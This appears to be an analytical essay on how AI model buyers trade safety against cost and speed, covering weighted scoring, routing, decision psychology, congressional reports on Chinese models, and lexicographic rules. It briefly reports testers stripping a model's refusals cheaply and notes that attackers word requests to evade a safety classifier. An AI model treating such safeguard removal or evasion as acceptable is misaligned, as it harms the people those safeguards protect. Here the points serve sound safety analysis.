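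The scoring formula in *LIDSA* allows a faster response to make up for a large loss of safety. Response time has a weight of 0.40, logical accuracy 0.30, the role-safety rate 0.20, and correctly formatted output 0.10. The speed score falls steadily from 1 for an instant reply to 0 for one that takes five seconds. A reply that comes one second sooner therefore adds 0.08 to the total, as much as 40 percentage points on the role-safety rate. A model with a role-safety rate of zero could still score 0.80. The formula disqualifies models with a logical accuracy below 0.50 but sets no minimum for safety. However, a late instruction at a junction could itself cause a crash, so response time is partly a measure of safety in that setting.

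### When a pass mark works as a veto

A buyer might try to exclude unsafe models by requiring a minimum total score. If safety has weight w, a model that scores 0 on safety can still earn up to 1 − w by getting full marks on everything else. The minimum is therefore certain to reject such a model only if it is higher than 1 − w.

With weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, the pass mark has to be above 0.80, which is what C scored, to rule out a model that fails completely on safety. With equal weights, it has to be above 0.67.

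The same reasoning gives the minimum safety score that a pass mark implies. A model with a safety score of s can total at most 1 − w × (1 − s), so to reach a pass mark of m it needs

s ≥ 1 − (1 − m) / w

With equal weights and a pass mark of 0.70, the minimum safety score is 0.10. With three models on the list, that score corresponds to an attack success rate of 27.2%, and C fails. When D is added, it corresponds to 77.6%, and C passes easily. A pass mark on rescaled scores therefore excludes models that are close to the worst one on the list, however good or bad that one is.

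The pass mark can also reject models for the wrong reason. With equal weights, a mark that rejects every model scoring zero on safety also rejects every model scoring zero on price or speed. A, the safest model, fails with 0.33 because it is the slowest and most expensive. With weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, a mark above 0.80 rejects all three models. To exclude models that score zero on safety but not those that score zero on price alone, the buyer has to give safety more weight than price and set the mark between one minus the safety weight and one minus the price weight.

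Kujawski's simpler advice is not to use compensatory rules for "musts". Lonkar requires a minimum total score and sets a separate maximum error rate for each critical item, so limiting those errors no longer depends on the weights.

### The case for weighted sums

Supporters of weighted sums can accept all of this and still prefer stated weights to unstated ones. *MERCI Cards* argues that weights make a team's priorities "explicit and auditable". If a model did badly on one dimension in the last round, the team can raise that dimension's weight and cite the earlier results as the reason.

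Joonbakhsh and colleagues make a similar case for transparency. Their tool shows how much each attribute contributes to each total, and it varies the weights by 20% to see whether the ranking holds. In the three-model example, this check would show that B's lead is fragile, because C overtakes B if the buyer cuts the safety weight from 0.33 to 0.27 and splits the 0.06 between price and speed.

But auditors need to see more than the weights. Safety has a weight of one third both before and after D joins the list, so anyone who checked only the weight would miss the fall in the trade-off rate. Auditors also need to see the evidence behind the scores. Joonbakhsh and colleagues sorted 30,214 online comments about models by topic and found only ten about safety. Their tool scores a quality such as safety only for models with at least three relevant comments, so ten comments could give at most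 three models a safety score.

The buyer can remove D's influence by fixing the scales before looking at the candidates. The Government Analysis Function distinguishes a global scale, whose ends the buyer sets independently of the options, from a local scale, whose ends are the best and worst options available. The buyer then sets each attribute's weight by asking how much it would matter to go from one end of its scale to the other. This is called swing weighting. A weight given to "safety" without reference to a scale has no definite meaning, and people tend to set such weights badly.

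Suppose the buyer fixes the scales at 0 to 100% for the attack success rate, $0 to $10 for price and 0 to 5 seconds for response time, and keeps the original rates of $0.32 per percentage point and $3 per second. The full ranges are then worth $32, $10 and $15. Dividing each by their sum of $57 gives weights of 0.56, 0.18 and 0.26. B scores 0.79, C 0.76, A 0.60 and D 0.45, and B wins whether or not D is on the list.

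Fixed scales remove D's influence, but a low price can still make up for poor safety. B costs $6 more than C in price and waiting combined and is 24 points safer, so C wins for any buyer who values a point at less than $0.25. The buyer does gain an explicit dollar value per safety point, which people can defend or dispute. The Government Analysis Function goes further and keeps cost out of the weighted sum. Analysts add up the benefits, plot them against cost, and ask the decision-makers whether each improvement is worth the extra money, so a low price can win only with their explicit approval.

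### Weights that change with each request

Fixed weights are a poor fit for a service that receives both ordinary and dangerous requests, because how much safety matters depends on the request. A model's willingness to explain how to make a weapon matters most when a user asks for those instructions, but it has no bearing on a request for help with a spreadsheet. A router can take this difference into account.

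Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) built such a router in *Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing*. They use "security" to mean refusing harmful requests, resisting malicious instructions, and related qualities such as protecting private information. The router chooses among 144 options (12 models, each with 12 settings for answer length) and works in three steps.

First, a small classifier estimates the probability, w, that the request is security-sensitive. Second, the router predicts how useful and how secure each option's answer would be, and combines the two:

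quality = (1 − w) × usefulness + w × security

Third, it picks the option with the highest value of (1 − μ) × quality − μ × cost. The operator sets μ between 0 and 1, choosing a higher value the more they care about cost. For example, w might be close to 0 for a recipe request and close to 1 for a request to write a phishing email.

Models rank differently for security than for usefulness. Foundation-Sec-8B, a model specialised in security, came first of the 12 for security and ninth for usefulness, while Qwen3.5-27B came ninth for security and fourth for usefulness. Zhang and colleagues measured performance on a scale where 0 is random choice and 100 is a perfect choice for every request. Their router scored 60.9, and the best existing one scored 48.0. Their router's score fell by 6.9 points when they replaced the changing weight with a fixed one, because any fixed weight gives security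 too little influence on harmful requests or too much on ordinary ones.

The method depends on recognising dangerous requests. The classifier identified 99.6% of security-sensitive requests of the types it had seen in training, but only 74.2% of those from new sources. The router therefore treated about a quarter of the latter as ordinary and chose a model for them mainly on usefulness and cost. People who want help with an attack also have a strong reason to word their requests so that the classifier misses them.

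Even when the router classifies a request correctly, a low cost can outweigh poor security. Suppose w = 1 and the operator sets μ at 0.5. An option with a security score of 0.9 and a cost of 0.5 gets 0.20 overall, while one with a security score of 0.6 and a cost of 0.1 gets 0.25, so the router picks the less secure option. Security and cost often conflict less than this, because a safe answer to a harmful request can be a short refusal, which costs little. Qwen3-Coder-30B was most secure when limited to 120 tokens, but it needed about 4,000 to be most useful. Zhang and colleagues call their router "a cost-aware routing layer, not a safety guarantee".

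## How buyers weigh safety against cost

In a weighted sum, safety is traded for a lower price at a fixed rate, but people are less consistent. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that how much safety people give up depends partly on how the question is worded. Most of their experiments concern roads and medicine, but the results also suggest how buyers might react to a table that lists safety beside price.

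### Choosing a road safety programme

The best-known example comes from *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, 1988). Participants read that traffic accidents killed about 600 people a year in Israel and that the transport ministry was considering two programmes to reduce that number.

| Programme | Expected casualties per year | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| X | 500 | $55 million |
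| Y | 570 | $12 million |

When participants had to choose a programme, 67% picked X. Other participants did a task called matching, in which they saw the same table with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the two programmes equally attractive. Someone who wrote $40 million for the cost of X, for example, should prefer Y when X actually costs $55 million. Only 4% of these participants gave answers that implied a preference for X.

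The choice and matching tasks involve the same trade-off. Programme X prevents 70 more casualties than Programme Y and costs $43 million more, or about $614,000 per additional casualty prevented. Most people who chose between the programmes accepted that price, while nearly everyone who did the matching task set a lower one.

This is hard to reconcile with the standard theory of choice, which assumes that people have stable preferences and that any sound method of asking will reveal the same ones. Tversky and colleagues proposed instead that people weigh attributes differently in different tasks, and that they favour the more important attribute more strongly when choosing than when matching, a pattern known as the prominence effect.

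Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) asked people to evaluate gambles in different ways and got results that did not fit the 1988 theory that the weights change. They concluded that the task instead changes how people combine the information. Under some conditions, people seemed to add probability and value when rating a gamble's attractiveness but multiply them when pricing it. The designer of a comparison tool could correct for a change in weights by adjusting them, but if people switch to another formula, a weighted sum may not reproduce their choices with any weights.

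### Choosing a treatment

In *The prominence effect in health-care priority setting*, Persson, Erlandsson and colleagues (2022) gave both tasks to the same people, asking 1,217 Swedish adults to imagine deciding which treatments patients should get.

The first scenario involved about 1,000 cancer patients who would die within a year without treatment. Two treatments would each give them another 10 to 15 years. One cost 1 million Swedish kronor per patient and killed 1% of patients during treatment. The other killed nobody, but its price was left blank. In the second scenario, about 300 people were bedridden and in severe pain from a slipped disc. One treatment paralysed 2% of them from the waist down, and the other paralysed nobody.

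In the first stage, participants wrote down the price that would make the safer treatment exactly as attractive as the riskier one. A participant who wrote 1.1 million kronor for the cancer treatment was willing to pay an extra 100,000 per patient. For 1,000 patients, that comes to 100 million kronor to prevent ten deaths, or 10 million per death prevented.

After answering some unrelated questions, participants moved to the second stage, where they saw the same scenarios with their own prices filled in and had to pick a treatment. Nobody had told them during the first stage that they would choose later. Because participants had set the prices to make the treatments equally good, Persson and colleagues compared the choices with an even split.

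The team repeated the experiment with 126 people from the mailing list of an international society on priorities in health. About 82% of them had worked on priority setting, most often as researchers.

| Group | Scenario | People with usable prices | Chose the safer treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish adults | Cancer | 660 | 90% |
| Swedish adults | Slipped disc | 844 | 94% |
| Experts | Cancer | 107 | 81% |
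| Experts | Slipped disc | 113 | 86% |

The experts chose the safer treatment eight or nine percentage points less often than the public did, but a large majority still chose it. Experts with direct experience of priority setting answered almost exactly like the other experts. In the Swedish sample, the effect was similar for men and women and for people with and without a background in health care.

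The percentages exclude anyone who priced the safer treatment no higher than the riskier one, a rule Persson and colleagues set in advance. In the cancer scenario, this removed 46% of the Swedish sample. The researchers think most of these answers were protests against putting a price on health. Even if everyone excluded would have picked the riskier treatment, 49% of all the Swedish participants would still have chosen the safer cancer treatment and 65% the safer treatment for a slipped disc. That assumption is very pessimistic, because someone who objects to pricing health is unlikely to accept ten deaths to save money. For the experts, who gave far fewer unusable answers, the same calculation gives 69% and 77%.

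Persson and colleagues accept that they measured how common the preference for safety was, but not how strong. If two treatments are equally attractive, a slight leaning towards safety is enough to decide between them, and making the less safe one a krona cheaper might reverse the choice. They suggest asking people how much more the safer treatment would have to cost before they changed their minds, and predict a substantial amount. The road safety result supports their prediction, since a tie-break can't explain it. Nearly all the matching answers implied that Y was better than X at the stated costs, yet two thirds of the people who had to choose took X.

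Another limitation is that the safer treatment always had a risk of zero. People find it especially attractive to remove a harm completely, so the effect might be weaker for a choice between risks of 1% and 2%. Buyers of AI models nearly always choose between risks above zero, because no test can show that a model will never help with something harmful.

### Which attribute stands out

A tool that asks buyers to set weights, or to name the price at which two models would be equally good, resembles the matching task, while a table from which they pick a model resembles the choice task. Participants in the medical and road safety experiments were not choosing AI models, but if the results carry over, buyers would trade away more safety when setting weights than when choosing. A plain table with a safety column might then make them more protective of safety.

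Whether buyers choose the safer model depends partly on whether safety stands out to them. Arithmetic of Compassion's *The Prominence Effect* gives the example of a car buyer who avoids a difficult comparison by simply choosing the safest car. But the same page describes American leaders who call preventing genocide a core national interest and often do nothing when one threatens. People can say an attribute matters most and still not act on it when they decide. Evangelidis's *Preference Construction under Prominence* describes the usual assumption that consumers prefer the product they consider better on its most important attribute. Under that assumption, we would expect safe choices only from buyers who put safety first.

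Quality may well stand out more than safety when people compare models. Microsoft calls it the most common selection criterion, and its comparison menu always keeps quality on one axis. A developer who picks the model with the highest quality score can also easily justify the choice to a manager. The prominence effect would then lead buyers to neglect both safety and price, and to pay too much for a small gain in quality. If several models have nearly the same quality, however, buyers need another reason to choose between them. A developer with a monthly budget would probably look at price next, while a compliance officer who has to answer for incidents would look at safety.

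Persson and colleagues think that the prominence effect is stronger when public debate relies on principles such as "never compromise on the quality of care", and weaker when people can see what else the money could buy. They therefore favour structured comparisons, in which decision-makers have to justify what they rejected as well as what they chose. A table that lists both safety and price may give buyers a reason to care about safety but also a reason to accept less of it. Persson and colleagues regard this greater willingness to trade as an improvement, but that leaves open whether people are right to refuse some trades.

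### How people set weights

Decision analysts usually prefer explicit weights to a quick choice from a table. *Ameliorating Mental Mistakes in Tradeoff Studies* (Smith, Son and colleagues, 2007) traces the idea to a 1772 letter in which Benjamin Franklin described adding up weighted considerations. Franklin had noticed that people deciding over several days think of different reasons at different times. Writing the reasons down lets people consider them together. But somebody still has to choose the weights, and experiments have found at least two common errors.

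One error is to set the weight on safety without considering the range of attack success rates on the list. If the weight is fixed, each percentage point counts for less when the range is wider, as happened when a fourth model joined the weighted-sum example. A buyer who values a point equally on every list therefore has to raise the weight as the range widens. The decision researchers Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber found in 1993 that people do not adjust their weights enough when the range changes. A buyer who adjusts too little will give too much weight to trivial differences between similar models, and too little to large differences on a list that includes some very unsafe ones.

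The other error comes from how finely a comparison table divides the attributes. In 1988 Martin Weber, Franz Eisenführ and Detlof von Winterfeldt found that people gave an attribute more total weight when it was split into detailed parts than when it appeared as a whole. In the extreme case, a buyer weights every column equally. With one column each for safety, price and speed, safety gets a third of the weight. If the designer splits safety into weapons, fraud and copyright, it gets three fifths. If the designer instead splits price into the price of reading text and the price of writing it, and speed into the delay before the first word and the rate afterwards, safety gets a fifth. Real buyers probably don't go that far, but the designer can still shift their weights without changing any facts about the models.

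The order of questions can also matter. Smith and colleagues cite a survey in which students reported how happy they were and how many dates they had had in the past month. The answers were almost unrelated when the happiness question came first, but the correlation rose to 0.66 when the dating question came first, apparently because students used their dating life to judge their happiness. Similarly, answering a question about the monthly AI bill just before one about overall satisfaction with a model could lead buyers to give cost more weight than they otherwise would.

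The model a company already uses could also affect how it weighs safety against cost. People tend to judge options against their present situation and to feel losses more strongly than gains. A company with a safe, expensive model may see a cheaper one as a loss of safety, while a company with the cheaper model may see the safer one mainly as a price rise. Both companies could therefore keep their current models, even though they are choosing between the same two.

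Smith and colleagues looked for such mistakes in about 200 trade-off studies from a university engineering course and from industry. They warn that the original psychological experiments did not closely resemble these studies, and that testing every bias in realistic conditions could take decades. Some of their remedies are still easy to apply, such as including an option with extreme values. If that option wins, there is probably something wrong with the requirements or the structure of the comparison. A buyer could add an imaginary model that is free and instant but carries out every harmful request. If that model comes first, the weight on safety is too low. The buyer should set the scoring scales before adding it, so that its extreme values don't stretch them.

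### What shoppers pay for lower risk

Consumer researchers have estimated how much more people would pay for safer products. In 1987 the economists Kip Viscusi, Wesley Magat and Joel Huber published a survey about household products, including an insecticide that cost $10 a bottle and caused 15 poisonings for every 10,000 bottles. On average, parents said they would pay $2.38 more for a version that caused five poisonings and $8.09 more for one that caused none.

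They were therefore willing to pay about $0.24 for each of the first ten poisonings prevented per 10,000 bottles, but $1.14 for each of the last five. Most weighted sums use a straight-line safety scale, which would give every poisoning prevented the same value. The higher value for the last five also supports the suspicion that Persson and colleagues got such high percentages partly because their safer treatments carried no risk.

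The survey also asked about a cheaper insecticide that caused 16 poisonings per 10,000 bottles instead of 15. More than two thirds of parents said they would not buy it at any price. These parents had put modest dollar values on making a product safer, but they refused any discount for making it slightly more dangerous, even though one more or one fewer poisoning per 10,000 bottles is a small change.

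The purchases were hypothetical, and parents were thinking about their own children. A company that chooses a model for customer service is spending its own money to reduce a risk that falls largely on other people. Its finance department may also refuse to accept "at any price" as an answer. The insecticide results are therefore a poor guide to how much companies would pay for safety, but they suggest that a buyer's answer depends on whether the seller presents the difference between two models as an improvement or as a discount.

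### Chinese models in American companies

A congressional investigation provides some evidence about real companies. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published a report on American firms that use Chinese open-weight models. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone can download a model, adapt it and run it on their own servers.

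Chairmen Garbarino and Moolenaar concluded that businesses from start-ups to Fortune 500 companies were adopting Chinese models because they were inexpensive, customisable and competitive with leading American ones. Their three case studies were Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation Into National Security Risks* (2026), published when the investigation opened in April, quoted Airbnb's public explanation that it preferred Alibaba's Qwen models to American ones because Qwen was "fast and cheap", which doesn't mention safety.

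IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports how much two companies use Chinese models. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models that handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models on which it spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs. Neither company had paid any Chinese developer.

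*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) quotes Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, as saying that companies "will, as always, ignore security and safety issues" to lower their upfront costs. The chairs made a similar point with an older example. In 2012 another House committee warned that equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks. Small and rural phone carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and it worked, and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace it. If that account is right, the government's public warning did not outweigh the low price for these carriers.

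The case studies don't support the word "ignore". Airbnb runs its models on servers in the United States, and the committees accept that this substantially reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China. DoorDash had a process for authorising models. The committees also reviewed internal evaluation records, so at least some testing took place. These precautions may have been too weak, but they show that the companies considered at least some of the risks.

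Companies may also choose Chinese models for their capabilities and greater customisation, not just their lower cost, as the committee chairs acknowledged in a letter to DoorDash reproduced in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a blog post based on roughly the first 20 of the report's 50 pages, the best American open-weight model came tenth in a recent independent ranking, behind six Chinese ones. A company that wanted to run a model on its own servers might therefore have picked a Chinese one even at equal prices.

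The chairs were promoting a policy under which Washington would support American open-weight models and keep Chinese ones out of federal contract work and high-risk parts of critical infrastructure. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) presented the problem as one of supply, in which American companies may have to choose between expensive or proprietary American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. The three companies are not a representative sample, so they can't show how common such choices are. Bot Mutiny cites a broader figure from the chairs, that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading open-model library over a year. But a download may be only a trial. DoorDash's engineers, for instance, had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers.

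The chairs wrote mainly about espionage, cyberattacks and dependence on China, which are different concerns from a leaderboard's safety score. A Chinese model could therefore refuse every harmful request and still worry them. They also warned that Chinese models can differ in behaviour and security in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. Bot Mutiny cites a finding that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt touched on politically sensitive topics, which a buyer would not have seen in a comparison table.

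### Cost pressure in 2026

*AI's price tag is starting to shape its path through the enterprise* (Kelly, 2026) reported in October that 89% of organisations had scaled back or redesigned their AI plans that year because of token costs. The figure comes from Cloudera, which sells a data platform to large companies and may benefit if they worry about paying for AI by the token. The same survey answer could also cover cancelling a project, shortening prompts or switching to a cheaper model, and only the switch might have meant accepting a less safe model.

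*Over half of businesses admit they're facing significantly higher AI costs* (Cawley, 2026) reported in November that most businesses were paying much more than they had expected, even though the price of tokens had fallen. Bills can rise while prices fall because they also depend on usage. If the price per token halves while usage triples, the bill goes up by half. A buyer facing a higher bill might think of price as the urgent problem even though every model on the list has become cheaper. Higher usage also increases the saving from switching to a cheaper model. If the difference is $3 per million tokens, a company that uses a billion tokens a month would save $3,000 a month, and one that uses ten billion would save $30,000.

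Developers behaved as if customers cared about price. In June, Alibaba cut the price of its Qwen models on Qoder, its coding platform, during American working hours. *Alibaba slashes Qwen AI model price during US working hours* (Shen, 2026) described the cut as part of a fight for users. By the end of August, OpenAI was planning to cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%, and Anthropic had dropped a planned price rise for Claude Sonnet 5. *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu Sha, 2026) attributed both companies' decisions to competition from China.

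Price cuts of this size can remove the trade-off. Suppose a safer model costs $5 per million tokens and a less safe one costs $1. If the safer model's developer cuts its price by 80%, both cost $1 and buyers no longer save money by accepting the extra risk. A company that then switches to the safer model has not necessarily started to care more about safety.

A model with a low price per million tokens may also bring later costs that the price doesn't include. DoorDash told investigators that it could take up to six months to replace one Chinese model it had built into a larger system, though it could move most of its other uses almost immediately. The chairs noted that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A company that later discovers a safety problem in an embedded model has to pay to replace it, or keep using it despite the problem in the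 meantime.

### What a purchase reveals about the buyer

None of these figures shows how much safety the companies knowingly gave up. An economist might try to estimate this from their purchases. Suppose a company picks a model that costs $3 less per million tokens than a rival model but has an attack success rate ten points higher. If the company knew both rates and the models were otherwise equal, it must value avoiding each extra point at less than $0.30 per million tokens.

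That estimate changes if the company has added safeguards. A filter that blocks 90% of the harmful answers from either model reduces the gap from ten points to one. The purchase then shows only that the company values a point at less than $3, so a buyer who cares ten times as much about safety could have made the same decision. Running a model on servers in the United States similarly reduces the risk of sending data abroad. An outsider who sees the model's name and published score, but not the safeguards, will tend to underestimate how much the buyer cares about safety.

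The published score may not even describe the model in use. Airbnb customises its versions of Qwen, which can change what they refuse. The chairs and Bot Mutiny both describe an extreme example, in which testers reduced the refusal rate of Chinese developer Zhipu's newest open-weight model from about 95% to between 3% and 6%, for an estimated $4,400. A company that adapts a model for customer support has no reason to remove its safeguards deliberately, but it would have to test its own version to know how safe that version is.

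A company's choice of model doesn't show how it values safety if the company never saw a safety score. Some buyers could not have looked one up. Anysphere, which makes Cursor, built its main coding model, Composer 2, on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and this became public only after an independent developer identified it. Until then, Cursor's customers could compare its price and speed with those of other tools, but they couldn't check the base model's safety record. The chairs have proposed an "AI bill of materials", which would list the models inside a product.

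To separate these explanations, researchers could give procurement staff the same list of models, show the safety column to a random half, and compare the choices. If the column made no difference, the staff either did not care about the scores or did not believe them. To measure how much they cared, the researchers could then lower the price of a less safe model step by step until each person switched to it. This is close to the follow-up Persson and colleagues suggested for medical treatments, and it would give a trade-off rate in dollars per percentage point. Asking the same people to set weights a few weeks earlier would test whether they give up more safety when they fill in a formula than when they pick a model from a table.

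## Lexicographic rules: putting safety first without exception

A buyer unwilling to trade any safety for a lower price can rank the two attributes instead of weighting them. Under a lexicographic rule, the buyer compares models on the most important attribute first and uses the next one only to break ties. The name comes from dictionaries, where "azure" precedes "bad" because "a" comes before "b", whatever letters follow.

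The Department for Communities and Local Government's *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009), a manual for British officials, sets out the procedure. The buyer compares every option on the top criterion. If one option is best, it wins and the process stops. If several tie for best, the buyer compares only those on the second criterion, and continues until one option is left or the criteria run out. With safety first and price second, model X beats model Y if

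- X has the lower attack success rate, or
- the two rates are equal and X is cheaper.

In the weighted-sum example, A carried out 2% of harmful requests and cost $10 per million tokens, B carried out 6% and cost $4, and C carried out 30% and cost $1. Under the lexicographic rule, A wins because it carried out the smallest share of harmful requests. It would still win if it cost $10,000 and B were free.

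The rule is attractive partly because the buyer needs only an order of importance, not weights. It also prevents the rank reversal that happened when D, a very unsafe model, joined the list and lifted C above B, because a new model can take first place but can't change the order of the others. Even so, the Department for Communities and Local Government notes that the rule has contributed little to public-sector decisions.

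### Why no single score can reproduce the rule

If safety and price can vary continuously, no formula can combine them into one score that always agrees with the lexicographic rule. The economist Gérard Debreu proved this by contradiction in *Representation of a preference ordering by a numerical function* (1954).

1. Take any level of safety and imagine two models at that level, one costing $1 and the other $2. They tie on safety, so the cheaper one must get the higher score. Their two scores mark the ends of a gap on the number line.
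2. Do the same at a safer level. Both of the safer models must score higher than both of the less safe ones, so the new gap lies entirely above the old one. Gaps for different safety levels therefore never overlap.
3. Every gap, however narrow, contains a fraction such as 3/7. Pick one fraction from each gap. Since the gaps don't overlap, every safety level now has a fraction of its own.
4. There aren't enough fractions for this. It is possible to arrange all the fractions in one endless numbered list, but not all the decimals between 0 and 1. Given any list of decimals, someone can write a new one that differs from the first entry in its first digit, from the second entry in its second digit, and so on. The new decimal is nowhere on the list.

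The result applies to every formula, including weighted sums and geometric means. Martin Smith shows in *How to Model Lexical Priority* that giving safety infinite weight doesn't help either. In his example, a doctor can cure a fatal disease with any of three drugs, which have a 20%, a 1% and a 1 in 10 million chance of killing the patient. If death counts as infinitely bad, any chance of death is infinitely bad too, so all three drugs get the same score. A lexicographic rule keeps deaths separate from lesser harms and picks the third drug.

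However, Debreu's theorem requires a continuous range of safety levels, and buyers only have a finite number to compare. A test with 400 requests, for example, has only 401 possible results. For any finite list of models, a large enough weight on safety gives the same ranking as the lexicographic rule. Among A, B and C, A ranks first when the weight on safety is above 82%, and any such weight also ranks B above C.

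A was 4 percentage points safer than B and cost $12 more in price and waiting time combined, so any trade-off rate above $3 per point picks A. If A's developer raised its price to $40, the rate would have to exceed $10.50. The lexicographic rule picks A in both cases. To match the rule on every possible list of models, a buyer needs a rate high enough for the largest cost difference combined with the smallest safety difference. If models never differ by more than $100 in price and waiting time, and the smallest safety difference a test can detect is a quarter of a point, any rate above $400 per point is enough.

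For a company that uses a billion tokens a month, that comes to $400,000 a month for each percentage point, compared with $320 under the earlier equal weights. In practice, then, the dispute between the two kinds of rule is about how much weight to give safety. Anyone who holds that safety always comes first has to accept paying a rate this high.

### When a few test failures decide

Suppose the figures for A and B come from a test of 100 requests, of which A carried out two and B carried out six. If the models were equally safe, eight failures would split at least this unevenly about 28% of the time. The result is therefore only weak evidence of a difference, but under the lexicographic rule it is enough to require buying A.

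Ties, which would let cost or speed decide, are also uncommon. Two models that would each carry out 4% of requests in the long run would carry out the same number in a test of 100 only about one time in seven. The other six times, the choice would depend on chance, and the buyer would pay whatever the chosen model cost.

A supporter of the rule can reply that the buyer should test more. With 400 requests and the same rates, A would have 8 failures and B 24, a split that chance would produce less than 1% of the time. But the strict rule treats smaller gaps as decisive too, and telling 2% from 3% with the usual standard of evidence takes roughly 2,000 requests per model. Telling 2.0% from 2.1% takes about 150,000.

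Weighted sums use the same unreliable figures, but noise can do more damage under a lexicographic rule. At the equal-weights rate, one unlucky failure in 100 counts against a model as much as an extra $0.32 per million tokens. Under the lexicographic rule, the same failure can make the model lose the contract, even to a rival that charges a hundred times as much.

### Ignoring small differences

The obvious fix is to treat small differences in safety as ties. The psychologist Amos Tversky studied such rules in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) and called them lexicographic semiorders. Manzini and Mariotti define them in *Choice by lexicographic semiorders* (2012) as rules that decide between two options by the first criterion on which they differ by more than a fixed amount.

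This example uses a tolerance of 5 percentage points, leaves out response time, and adds an invented model, E, which carries out 10% of harmful requests and costs $2.

| Comparison | Gap in attack success rate | Which attribute decides | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (2%, $10) and B (6%, $4) | 4 points | Price | B |
| B (6%, $4) and E (10%, $2) | 4 points | Price | E |
| A (2%, $10) and E (10%, $2) | 8 points | Safety | A |

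Under this rule, B beats A, E beats B, and A beats E, so whichever model the buyer has, another ranks above it. A company that followed the rule would move from A to B to save $6, from B to E to save another $2, and then back to A for $8 more. It would have paid for three migrations and be using the same model as before.

A committee that compares models two at a time would stop sooner, but the order of the comparisons would then determine the winner. B beats A, E beats B, and A beats E, so the chair can make any of the three win by leaving it out of the first round. If the committee starts with A and B, for example, B wins and then loses to E.

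Tversky reported that people's choices predictably form such cycles under specially designed conditions. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, found that very few people repeated the cycles with Tversky's gambles. A purchasing rule has the same problem either way, because software applying it would follow the cycle every time.

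Manzini and Mariotti extended Tversky's idea from pairs to choices from a whole list, which suggests another repair. The buyer first removes every model more than 5 points less safe than the safest one, then takes the cheapest of the rest. From A, B and E, this removes E and selects B, with no cycle. But if A's developer withdraws it, B becomes the safest model, E is within 5 points of B, and the buyer picks E because it is cheaper. The buyer ends up with a less safe model because a product it wasn't going to buy has disappeared.

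### Small chances of grave harm

A buyer might give strict priority only to avoiding grave harms, such as deaths, rather than every kind of failure. Many moral theories contain priorities like this. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, for instance, held that knowingly punishing an innocent person is always wrong, whatever good would come of it. These theories are easiest to apply when people know what their actions will do. But a buyer of AI models can only choose between chances of harm, and two models will almost never carry exactly the same chance.

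The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a lexicographic rule for such cases as "implausibly fanatical", because it requires people to minimise the chance of a violation whatever they have to give up. If model X has a 1 in 10 million chance of contributing to a death over its lifetime and model Y has a 1 in 11 million chance, the buyer has to choose Y, however much more it costs.

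Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that anyone who believes in absolute priorities has three options. If the priority applies to any chance of harm, it forbids nearly everything. If it applies only when harm is certain, it forbids almost nothing and would never affect the choice of a model. If it applies above some level of risk, two actions that are acceptable separately can be forbidden together.

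Frank Jackson and Michael Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, illustrated this last difficulty with two skiers. Each skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and a marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier responsible. The marksman's moral theory permits killing a deliberate attacker but never an innocent person, and the skiers may be innocent because they may not know what they are doing. Suppose the theory allows a risk of up to 10% of killing an innocent person, and each skier has a 6% chance of being innocent. Each shot is then permissible. But the chance that at least one skier is innocent is 1 − 0.94², or 11.6%, so shooting both is forbidden.

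A company with many AI products would face the same puzzle. If it accepts at most a 1% annual chance of a grave incident, it can buy one model for customer service and another for coding, each with a 0.6% chance. Each model is within the limit, but together they carry a chance of about 1.2%.

Defenders of absolute priorities have several replies:

The company could apply the limit to all its purchases together. Huemer objects that any large system would then breach it. Even if a court convicted only when the chance of innocence was a thousandth of the limit, it would almost certainly punish an innocent person over millions of trials. Similarly, if each answer from a chatbot had a one in a million chance of causing grave harm, a service with 80,000 exchanges a day would reach a 1% limit in about three hours.

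**The limit could apply to the risk each person faces.** Aboodi, Borer and Enoch proposed this in 2008, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The marksman may then shoot both skiers, since neither faces more than a 6% chance of being wronged. Huemer answers with a soldier who can end a just war in two ways. He can shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being a non-combatant, or destroy one of ten cities, chosen at random, each with a million innocent people. With a limit of 10% per person, the soldier may destroy the city but may not shoot the man. A limit per user would likewise allow a product certain to injure some users, as long as nobody could tell in advance which ones.

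**One reply is to forbid only intended harm.** People usually know what they intend, so this rule avoids much of the uncertainty. Huemer points out that the uncertainty returns when someone intends to harm a person who may or may not be innocent. A company that picks a cheap model also doesn't intend the harm the model causes, so the rule would leave its whole decision to price.

One way to defend strict priorities is to let people ignore very small risks. Lee-Stronach (2017) takes this approach in *Moral priorities under risk*, and Martin Smith develops it. Smith considers a short drive to buy painkillers for a friend's headache, with a 1 in 10 million chance of a fatal accident. A strict priority of lives over headaches forbids the trip, but if people may ignore risks below 1 in 5 million, they can go.

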